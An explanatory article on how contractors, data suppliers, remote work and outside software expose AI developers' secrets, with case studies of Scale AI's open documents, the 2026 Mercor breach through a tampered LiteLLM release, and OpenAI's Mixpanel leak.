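# Security risks of contractors, outsourcing and remote work in AI development

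## Who has access to an AI developer's secrets

AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They all rely on some people who are outside their core staff or work away from their offices, and who may steal, leak or accidentally expose their technology. Contractors write and rate training data, specialist firms test the models, some engineers log in from home, and the developers' own programs contain a good deal of code that strangers wrote and published. Each arrangement gives more people, or another company's computers, a way to reach the developer's secrets.

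Developers have ordinary reasons for using outside workers and firms. Producing training material takes many people for short periods, and often requires doctors, lawyers or speakers of a particular language whom the developer has no other reason to employ. Outside firms may also be cheaper, and a safety assessment is more credible when it comes from someone who did not build the model.

### What there is to steal

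The best-known asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief would have a working product at once, and could adapt it and profit from it without further research. The file's size gives some protection. A developer can keep the file on a few guarded servers, and nobody can pass it on in conversation.

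An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. One example, which has long been public, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Stealing that method before it was published would not have given the thief a model to run, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but the thief could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

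According to the same report, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year. At that rate, a group that was a year behind and stole everything it had missed could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. The average includes published techniques, though, so one company's secrets would presumably save less. A thief also needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen technique, and some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks.

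Insights are also hard to guard because they are small. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop for the report said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Contractors more often handle training data and grading instructions, the written rules people use to score a model's answers, such as what counts as a complete proof or when the model should refuse. Someone who steals this material saves the cost of producing it and, perhaps more usefully, learns which skills a competitor is working on and how it measures them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition of an insight but include new methods of cleaning and selecting data. A folder of several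 thousand tasks with their scoring rules is hard to classify under this definition, since an experienced engineer could probably work out part of the method from it.

Developers also hold models that the public cannot use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and that it has no plans to release. Someone who gains unauthorised access to such a model can use its abilities before anyone outside has prepared for them. They can also save its answers in bulk and train another model on them, a process called distillation, which transfers some of the model's ability without access to its weights. After a few contractors gained unauthorised access to a different Anthropic model in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic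 Risk Report* that distillation was the use that worried him by far the most.

Personal data about staff, contractors and customers appeals to ordinary criminals, who can sell it or use it for fraud. A spy would mainly use it to get closer to the weights and insights. An attacker who knows an engineer's home address, debts or manager's name can write a more convincing fake email or make a more frightening threat.

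### The people and firms with access

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. The definition does not require employment, and CISA's examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. Because the definition includes past access, it also covers people who have left.

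Employees on site usually have the widest access and the closest supervision. They work on the company's network, behind badge-controlled doors, and a colleague may notice a stranger at a desk. Some employees know much more than others. A small research team can keep some techniques to itself, but many can be used only if engineers and IT staff know enough to apply them.

Remote employees may hold the same permissions but work in much less controlled surroundings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention homes, coworking spaces, conference venues and travel, where a bystander can read a screen or steal a laptop. CISA's insider threat guide, revised in September 2026, has more on how hybrid and remote work change an organisation's control over physical and digital access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An employer that never meets an employee in person also has a harder time checking that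 the person doing the work is the person it interviewed.

A contractor works for an organisation without being its employee, and is often hired through another firm. Contractors' access varies widely. One may work alongside employees for years with the same kind of badge and laptop, while another may see a single document for a week.

Data suppliers, the firms that organise contractors to write, label or rate training material, can involve very large numbers of people. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's own account, reported that roughly 50,000 people could use the company's models between May 2025 and April 2026 through the platforms on which it collects human feedback. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and the company acknowledged that someone with hostile aims could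 probably have got a job with one of the vendors. During the same eleven months, a technical flag switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons for these workers' traffic, along with the logging that would have shown Anthropic what the filters had missed.

Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent in that period. Its staff then read 92 transcripts, including all 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The access was also limited, since being able to talk to a model is far less access than being able to copy its weights. A headcount of 50,000 is hard to interpret without knowing what each person could reach.

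Outside testers are far fewer but may see much more. Abdullahi reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had given researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews (*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Sometimes a model is instead tested in an outside firm's environment, and the developer then depends on how well that firm has isolated it. Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests involved a third party's environment, as the company explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

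Software and cloud suppliers can have access to a developer's secrets without ever meeting its research staff. A cloud company owns the machines that store the model weights, a chat service stores the messages where researchers work out their ideas, and free software packages, many maintained by volunteers, run inside the developer's own code. Some suppliers are also competitors. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are also the three largest cloud providers.

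Some security specialists now count software among the insiders. In a definition published by Security Magazine in September 2026, Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a security vendor, included AI agents that act with delegated permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a possible leak in which a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code suggests a few lines to an employee, revealing a technique from files that the employee has no permission to open.

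### Malice, carelessness and stolen access

A malicious insider knowingly does something forbidden. According to CISA, many want revenge for a missed promotion or bonus or for losing their job, while others take proprietary material in the mistaken hope that it will advance their careers. An outside group can also bribe or threaten someone who already works at the company or, given enough time, train its own candidate and help that person get hired.

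A careless insider causes harm without meaning to. CISA's examples include letting a stranger follow through a secure door, losing a memory stick, and mistyping an address so that a confidential document goes to a competitor. In AI research, employees may also give away details over dinner or in a conference talk without realising they are secret, a risk that RAND's report singles out. The experts at RAND's workshop ranked methods that work through people above all other threats.

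In other cases, an attacker gets in by taking over an honest insider's account or device. The attacker usually wants credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. A fake login page can collect a password, and harmful software on a laptop can copy a token. The attacker may also use a supply-chain attack, which reaches the target through software or services the target gets from someone else. For example, someone might hide a few harmful lines of code in a popular free package. When the target's computers install the new version as a routine update, the code sends out any credentials it finds.

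Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists to rate how feasible various attacks would be for attackers at five levels of ability. The weakest is roughly a single person with limited expertise, several days and a budget of up to $1,000. The specialists thought that even this person could plausibly exploit exposed credentials, trick staff into granting access or compromise a piece of outside software. They reasoned that such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes, which is believable, though the ratings are the opinions of about 20 people, not counts of real break-ins.

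Malice, carelessness and stolen access can look identical in a developer's logs, which record only that an authorised account opened a file. They require different remedies. A background check may catch a thief, but it will not stop a trustworthy person from typing a password into a fake page.

### How a chain of subcontractors hides who has access

Suppose a developer contracts with a data supplier for 2,000 difficult chemistry questions with marked answers. The supplier is short of chemists, so it passes 600 of the questions to a staffing firm abroad. The firm hires a freelancer, Ana, and gives her a login to the task website and a grading guide. When Ana falls behind, she gives her password to a former classmate, who works evenings on a computer the whole family uses. The developer's user list has only one entry for this whole arrangement, a number assigned by the supplier. The supplier,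 the staffing firm, Ana, her classmate and the classmate's family can all open the guide, but the developer has a contract only with the supplier.

So far nobody has stolen anything. But if the guide appears on a public website, the developer can trace it only to the user number, and must then ask the supplier, which asks the staffing firm. When Ana quits, her login stays open until the staffing firm tells the supplier and the supplier tells the developer. Any background check the developer required covered, at best, only Ana.

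Two long-standing security principles limit the damage. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires, so Ana's login would open only the chemistry tasks she had accepted. Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets and systems so that no one person or supplier sees the whole. One supplier might handle chemistry and another programming, while neither learns how the developer uses the scores in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights. It helps less when the job requires knowing the secret, as Ana's does, because she cannot grade answers without reading the guide.

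### Two claims about outside and remote work

People who want developers to rely less on outsiders and remote staff make two claims, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 are relevant to both.

Contractors, outsourcing and remote work can all increase the number of people with access to an AI developer's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the risk of theft or leakage rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n people is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, or about 5% for 500 people and 39% for 5,000. In practice, some people are more likely to leak than others, and a leak by a rater who sees one set of chemistry questions does far less harm than a leak by a senior researcher. Outsourcing also does not always add many people. A contractor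 who does work an employee would otherwise have done adds no one except the administrators at the intermediary firm. Remote work adds no staff, but it adds risks from bystanders, home networks and shared computers.

The other claim concerns culture, the habits and loyalties that people pick up from working alongside one another. An employee who has lunch with the security team hears why a rule exists, has a career at the company to lose, and has colleagues who might notice money trouble or a grudge. A rater separated from the developer by three contracts may never have spoken to anyone there. If the claim is right, outside and remote workers should cause more leaks per head than employees on site. There is some reason to doubt it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that AI research has a culture of open discussion, which makes researchers readier to answer a stranger's technical questions,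 so closer contact with that culture might make some leaks more likely. Loyalty also does little to prevent leaks when an attacker already has an honest worker's password.

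## Scale AI's publicly readable documents, 2025

Scale AI, a data supplier based in San Francisco, ran projects for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents included some of the clients' training instructions. Business Insider reported this in June 2025, about two weeks after Meta, which competes with Google and xAI, had bought 49% of Scale.

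### What anyone with the link could read

Business Insider examined thousands of pages in 85 documents, some marked confidential. According to Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the documents included at least seven instruction manuals for Google. These described problems with Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, such as its trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should deal with them. Scale had tried to disguise its clients' identities, but some files still had Google's branding. The Meta files contained labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech, along with standards for how expressive it should sound. The documents also covered at least ten projects for xAI, including Project Xylophone, which had 700 prompts meant to improve the model's conversation on a wide range of subjects.

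A competitor could have learned which weaknesses Google was paying to fix and what it considered a good answer, and could have copied xAI's 700 prompts in minutes. Max Fenkell of Scale later wrote in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Fenkell was explaining why Scale does not sell data to Chinese developers, but they could have obtained the same information free through an open link.

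The manuals' value had probably fallen by the time Business Insider read them. Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024, so instructions for improving it were likely more than a year old. Their age also suggests that nobody disabled the links when the work ended.

Ticong reports that spreadsheets listed thousands of Scale's own contractors, with private Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had banned by mistake. A list of people with a grievance, an email address and recent work for a large AI developer would greatly help a spy looking for someone to bribe.

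Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. An outsider could have changed a contractor's rating or, if the file contained instructions, altered a rule so that contractors unknowingly produced bad training data. Business Insider did not report that anyone had done so.

TechBriefly (2025) reported no indication that the public files had led to a data breach. This offers limited reassurance, because Google Docs does not identify people who open a public document without an individual invitation. A competitor might have read and saved every page without leaving a record that Scale could find.

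### Why open links suited the work

Five current and former contractors told Business Insider that Google Docs was widely used at Scale, according to a New York Post article reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). The tool was convenient. A manager could write instructions, paste the link into a chat and have hundreds of people working from them within hours. Nobody had to create accounts, and when the client wanted changes, one edit updated the instructions for everyone.

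Restricting the same documents takes more work. Suppose a project has ten instruction documents and 2,000 contractors, 200 of whom leave and are replaced every week. A manager who kept a separate access list for each document would have to make 4,000 changes a week. Giving one group permission to open all ten would reduce this to 400, and software could make those changes when people joined or left. Strict access takes fairly little work to maintain once someone has set it up, but they have to do so before the project starts, when the client is waiting and the open link already works.

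After Business Insider asked questions, Scale said it was investigating and had "disabled any user's ability to publicly share documents" from systems it managed. Managers then had to share files with particular people or groups. Under this arrangement, strangers can no longer open a forwarded link, and someone who leaves the project loses access as soon as a manager removes them from the list. If a manual leaks, Scale knows whose accounts could open it.

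It does not know who was using those accounts. A contractor can still copy the text, photograph the screen or give a friend the password, as Ana did in the earlier example. If contractors use personal Gmail accounts, their employer also has little control over the security of those accounts.

Granting access individually also does little to stop leaks by people who are authorized to see the files. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor, a competing data supplier, over Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies concerning a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. If he did, closing the public links would not have prevented it.

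### Spam in Scale's work for Google

A related problem was that Scale often did not know who was doing the work, according to a June 2025 report in Inc. magazine. The report concerned Bulba Experts, a programme for training Google's AI ("Bulba" was the code name for Bard). The programme called for subject experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what Scale's internal documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes Inc.'s findings in detail.

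The contributors were independent contractors who worked through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms Scale owns. A former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved their work, told Inc. that there were no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees some clients required. The manager recalled that another team once assigned 800 spammers to the group at once. Many still got paid, and some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN, a service that hides where a person is connecting from. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes another former contributor from the same Inc. report, who said there had been "no authentication at the beginning".

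Weak identity checks harm both secrecy and data quality. If Scale could not recognise a banned contributor who returned under a new name, it also could not stop that person from seeing Google's instructions. Someone who joined to collect confidential manuals would have faced no more scrutiny than someone who joined to be paid for submitting gibberish.

Pasted chatbot answers can be harder to remove than gibberish. A data supplier can give three people the same question and keep the majority's answer. If each person independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But if two of them copy the same answer from a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority will also be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look reliable.

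Scale's countermeasures, as Landymore describes them, were crude. In memos, Scale called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This shut out honest workers there and could be bypassed with a VPN. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that guesses whether a chatbot wrote a text.

Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents and the former workers' accounts are good evidence that a lot of spam entered Scale's system, but they do not show how much of it reached Google or whether it made any of Google's models worse.

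By October 2026, Scale faced nearly the opposite complaint. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) covered a new report that the company was closely monitoring its highly educated data workers in Europe. Such monitoring may catch spammers and people who share accounts, but honest workers have to put up with it too.

### Meta's stake and the clients who left

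Meta announced its investment on 12 June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence". Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would follow him. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

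Other AI developers had reason to worry even if all of Scale's documents were private. They often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, and five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with it in 2024, around 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google now planned to cut ties and had spoken to several other suppliers that week. It had been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year, but the sources said the Meta deal prompted it to try to end all its key contracts with Scale. Google declined to comment.

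Reuters also reported that Microsoft was backing away from Scale AI and that xAI wanted to leave. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond, so the accounts of their reasons come from unnamed people.

OpenAI's position on Scale seemed to change within a week. On 13 June its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale as one of many suppliers. She argued that companies would slow innovation if they "ice each other out" after every acquisition (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). By 19 June OpenAI had confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. A spokesperson said the company had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's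 data. Reuters' sources also dated OpenAI's decision to several months before the deal, so Meta's stake does not seem to have been the original reason.

The open documents cannot explain these early decisions, because Reuters reported Google's plan and OpenAI confirmed its own before Business Insider published its findings. The documents may have made some clients less willing to return, but Google, Meta and xAI did not comment publicly on them, and no client is known to have left Scale because of the exposure.

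Scale responded to concerns about its ownership on 18 June in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (2025). Lauren Lennon and Alex Levinson wrote that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. They said Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily management, and would recuse himself from matters that created a conflict of interest. Droege told Bloomberg on 1 July that Meta, a customer since 2019, had "no preferential access" to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

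These are sensible protections, and Meta had a financial reason to respect them because its stake in Scale would lose value if clients left. But Wang had run Scale while it worked for Google, OpenAI and xAI, and access rules could not erase what he remembered. He still had a duty to keep clients' secrets, though it was hard for clients to check that he was doing so while he helped a competitor decide what to build.

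In the same post of 18 June, Scale assured customers that it kept each one's data "securely isolated" and that outside firms regularly tested its systems. It also listed its security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but a client that had checked only these would not have known about the links to the open documents. Business Insider reported on the documents within a week.

Scale's competitors, who stood to gain business, quickly promoted their independence. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the data supplier Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was "no longer optional", and the head of another supplier, Handshake, said that demand had tripled overnight. A client that leaves Scale no longer relies on a supplier in which Meta has a stake, but it has to show its instructions to a new workforce, and the old one still knows what it has seen. OpenAI had increasingly turned to Mercor, which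 later had a serious breach of its own. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that many developers wanted to hire data labellers in-house to keep their data secure. Doing so avoids an outside owner, but the developer then has to recruit, check and supervise the workers itself.

### Scale after the Meta deal

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees (14% of its staff) and 500 contractors, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Droege wrote in his memo that the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly, and that it hoped to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us" (quoted by The American Bazaar). Lost business was therefore probably one cause of the cuts, though not the only one.

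Scale has since moved towards building AI applications for companies and governments. In July 2026, Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months. The new chief executive, Francis deSouza, took over in August. Wang is both Meta's chief AI officer and the chairman of Scale's board, a more prominent position than the ordinary board seat described in June 2025. In its announcement of deSouza's appointment, Scale AI (2026) still said that its data supported model development at many of the major AI developers.

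In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that does this work. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team helps. If that is right, the two companies either never left completely or have since come back. Scale said it was still investing in the business and was reorganising the team to suit customers' changing needs.

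## The Mercor breach and leaks through outside software, 2025 and 2026

Mercor, a San Francisco data supplier that competes with Scale AI, suffered a data breach in March 2026 after hackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library it used. The breach began in code that neither Mercor nor its clients had written, whereas Scale had itself left documents open to anyone with a link. The Mercor breach may have exposed the personal records of tens of thousands of workers and, because its clients included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the training methods of several competitors.

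### What Mercor held

Three school friends founded Mercor in 2023. It began by using AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it moved into that business. Mercor says about 30,000 people now work through its platform each week.

One of them, a writer using the pseudonym Katya, described the work to 科技迷M (2026) in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. After an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin, she got an offer that required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers.

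Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training. This simple form of compartmentalisation limits what a talkative worker can give away. It does little against someone who copies Mercor's own records, because Mercor has to know which developer ordered each project to deliver the work and send the bill.

### How the attack reached Mercor

The attack started with Trivy, a program that developers run to check their code for security holes. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy and through it obtained the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM. Programmers use LiteLLM to connect their applications to AI services from many companies. In late March, TeamPCP used the maintainer's credentials to publish two tampered versions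 under the library's real name on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages.

The added code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and tokens and sent them to the attackers. The tampered versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that they were removed within hours of discovery.

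LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, so even 40 minutes would bring some 90,000 at an even rate (97 million ÷ 30 days ÷ 1,440 minutes × 40). Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems requesting an older, harmless version, so far fewer computers may have run the malicious code. But removing the package from PyPI does not recover the credentials it has already sent out, which keep working until their owners notice and replace them.

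A company that waited one day before installing any new version would have avoided both tampered versions. But new versions often fix security holes that attackers already know about, and waiting leaves those holes open longer.

It is less clear how the hackers got from LiteLLM to Mercor's files. The gang that claimed to have Mercor's data was Lapsus$, a group older than TeamPCP and known for stealing logins and extorting companies. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, though researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had begun working together. Perhaps the tampered library sent TeamPCP a key to one of Mercor's systems and TeamPCP shared it. Mercor has confirmed only that the attack on LiteLLM affected it.

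### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor disclosed the breach on 31 March, according to the compliance site compliancehub.wiki. The company told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said Mercor had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken.

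Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and began auctioning it. Samples that the gang published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The gang therefore probably had some real material, but the samples cannot show how much.

The Next Web presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding, but takes its breakdown from court filings and the hackers' claims. It lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The parts add up to about four terabytes, but this is weak confirmation because the people suing Mercor may have taken their figures from the hackers.

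The total is also a poor guide to what AI developers lost. Almost three quarters of it is video and identity documents. Grading guides are mostly text, and if each one is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would fill one gigabyte, about a four-thousandth of the claimed haul. That many could easily go unnoticed in the database or a few Slack channels. According to Nolan, reports that clients' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked were unconfirmed, and the size of the haul can't confirm them or rule them out.

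### How the clients responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its exposure. According to The Next Web, Google was also assessing the breach.

Meta's pause made sense because it stops new instructions from reaching a supplier whose systems may still be unsafe, but it cannot recover anything already stolen, and it interrupts the supply of training data. OpenAI could reasonably continue if it thought that Mercor had shut the hackers out, or that its current projects with Mercor were not very sensitive. Neither company has explained its decision publicly, so the pause does not prove that Meta lost more than OpenAI did.

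Seemingly minor details in such a leak can be useful to an intruder. Information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped a small group find Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, a few weeks later.

### The workers' lawsuits

Lisa Gill filed the first known class action on 1 April, the day after Mercor disclosed the breach. She sued on behalf of more than 40,000 contractors and customers whose names and Social Security numbers may have leaked, and alleges that Mercor relied on outside code without monitoring it properly. By 7 April there were five suits in federal courts in California and Texas, and by 22 April at least seven, as Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*.

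The claims against Mercor include negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. Courts infer an implied contract from how people behaved. A worker might argue, for example, that a company that demands a passport scan has in effect promised to keep it safe. People who applied to Mercor but never worked there may also have a claim. The law firm Hausfeld, which filed a suit on 21 April, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the exposed material belonged to both candidates and contractors.

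Apart from the breach, the workers object to how much data Mercor collected, including biometric data (measurements of a face or voice that can identify someone) and screenshots of their computers. According to an AI-generated summary from the OECD's incident monitor, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of monitoring them and sharing their data in violation of privacy and labour laws. These remain allegations.

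Mercor had a reason to collect much of this. At Scale, people had worked under false names and returned after bans because hardly anyone checked who they were. A supplier that records interviews, examines passports and takes screenshots can catch more of them, but it also creates a collection that is very attractive to thieves. Someone with Katya's interview and a copy of her passport might be able to pose as her when applying to another data supplier, and she couldn't change her face the way she could change a stolen password.

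Screenshots are a risk to clients too. If the software captures the screen every few minutes while a contractor works through a grading guide, the supplier will have a second copy of the guide among its personnel records, where the client may not think to ask about it. Deleting identity documents once someone has checked them, and screenshots after a week or two, would leave less to steal, but it would also leave the supplier with less evidence if it later suspected somebody of fraud.

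### Mercor's business since the breach

Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta's work. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained. 茄子 (2026) summarised the document in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the money came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor's main customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Meta had not resumed work by 22 July.

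In July Mercor was also in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). So the breach does not seem to have deterred most customers or investors. They may have concluded that little of value leaked, or they may have been worried but stayed because few other companies can find thousands of lawyers, doctors and bankers at short notice, and the alternatives have had problems too.

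### When competitors share a supplier

The Next Web points out that when several competitors rely on one data supplier, one breach can expose the secrets of all of them. Suppose four developers each use a different supplier, and each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one developer is hit is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and the chance that all four are hit is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If all four use the same supplier, both chances are 5%. An average of 0.2 developers are hit per year in either case, but with a shared supplier breaches are rarer and each one hits all four developers.

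Attackers do not choose their targets at random, which makes that trade harder to accept. A supplier that holds four developers' plans is worth far more effort to them than a supplier that holds one. The thief also sees how four competitors approach the same problem, which no single developer can. If one of them has a better way of grading legal reasoning, the thief can recognise it by comparison and copy only that. However, a large supplier can afford a security team that four small ones could not, so its chance of a breach may be lower than 5% despite the extra attention.

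The assumption that breaches at different suppliers are independent is also doubtful. By one estimate, LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. Four suppliers with no clients, staff or offices in common could all have lost their credentials within the same 40 minutes if they had installed the tampered version. A developer that spreads its work over several suppliers to limit the damage has more suppliers to check, and it gets less protection than the assumption implies if they run much the same software.

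Six months before the breach, Sherman (2025) urged AI developers in *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* to "Know Your Supplier" and to apply established cybersecurity practice to their data as well as looking for new, AI-specific risks. The Mercor breach supports the emphasis on established practice, since stealing credentials through a software update is an old method. A developer that took the advice might have asked Mercor whether it stored competitors' projects separately and how long it kept finished ones. The developer could hardly have learned that someone was about to tamper with LiteLLM, but using a different key for each client's files would limit what an intruder could reach with one stolen key.

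Knowledge can also pass between a supplier's clients without any break-in. A lawyer who spends a month learning what one developer considers a good contract analysis will remember it when writing criteria for another. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more clients there, including Chinese AI developers, two people told The Information for *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of Scale and of Micro1, another data supplier, have attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied that it was helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The accusation calls for some caution because the critics compete with Mercor for customers, but a client cannot easily check the denial.

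### The Mixpanel leak, November 2025

OpenAI had dealt with a milder supplier breach a few months earlier. It used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to record how people moved around the website for its API, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. On 26 November 2025, OpenAI notified customers that an attacker had broken into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a file of customer data.

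The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system types, and account IDs. OpenAI said the file did not include chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or identity documents. The attacker did not reach OpenAI's own systems. Mixpanel counted visits and clicks, work that gave it no access to model weights or training data.

The main danger was that criminals would use these details in fake emails, and OpenAI warned customers to expect them. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel and said it would review its other suppliers' security.

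Least privilege would have made even this leak smaller. OpenAI could have given each visitor a random number and kept the list of names to itself, and Mixpanel could have counted clicks just as well. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, a day before OpenAI's notice. For those 16 days, OpenAI could not tell its customers exactly what had leaked, because the evidence was on another company's computers.

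Mixpanel and Mercor were both outside suppliers that had data stolen, but the breaches differed in what clients had given each supplier, which a simple count of supplier breaches would not show. A developer cannot ask people to write and grade training data without showing them some of its methods, so it could not have made a breach at Mercor as harmless as the one at Mixpanel.

### Dragos's planted secrets, July to November 2026

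Mercor and OpenAI found out about their leaks. To see how often AI services leak without anyone noticing, a team at the security company Dragos hid secrets in nearly two million prompts and sent them to widely used services between July and November 2026. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November as *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

The services in the test included inference providers, companies that run AI models on their own machines for paying customers. Many customers reach them through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many providers, and the customer may know only the aggregator. The request often passes through more than one intermediary, and each can read the whole prompt and the answer, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026).

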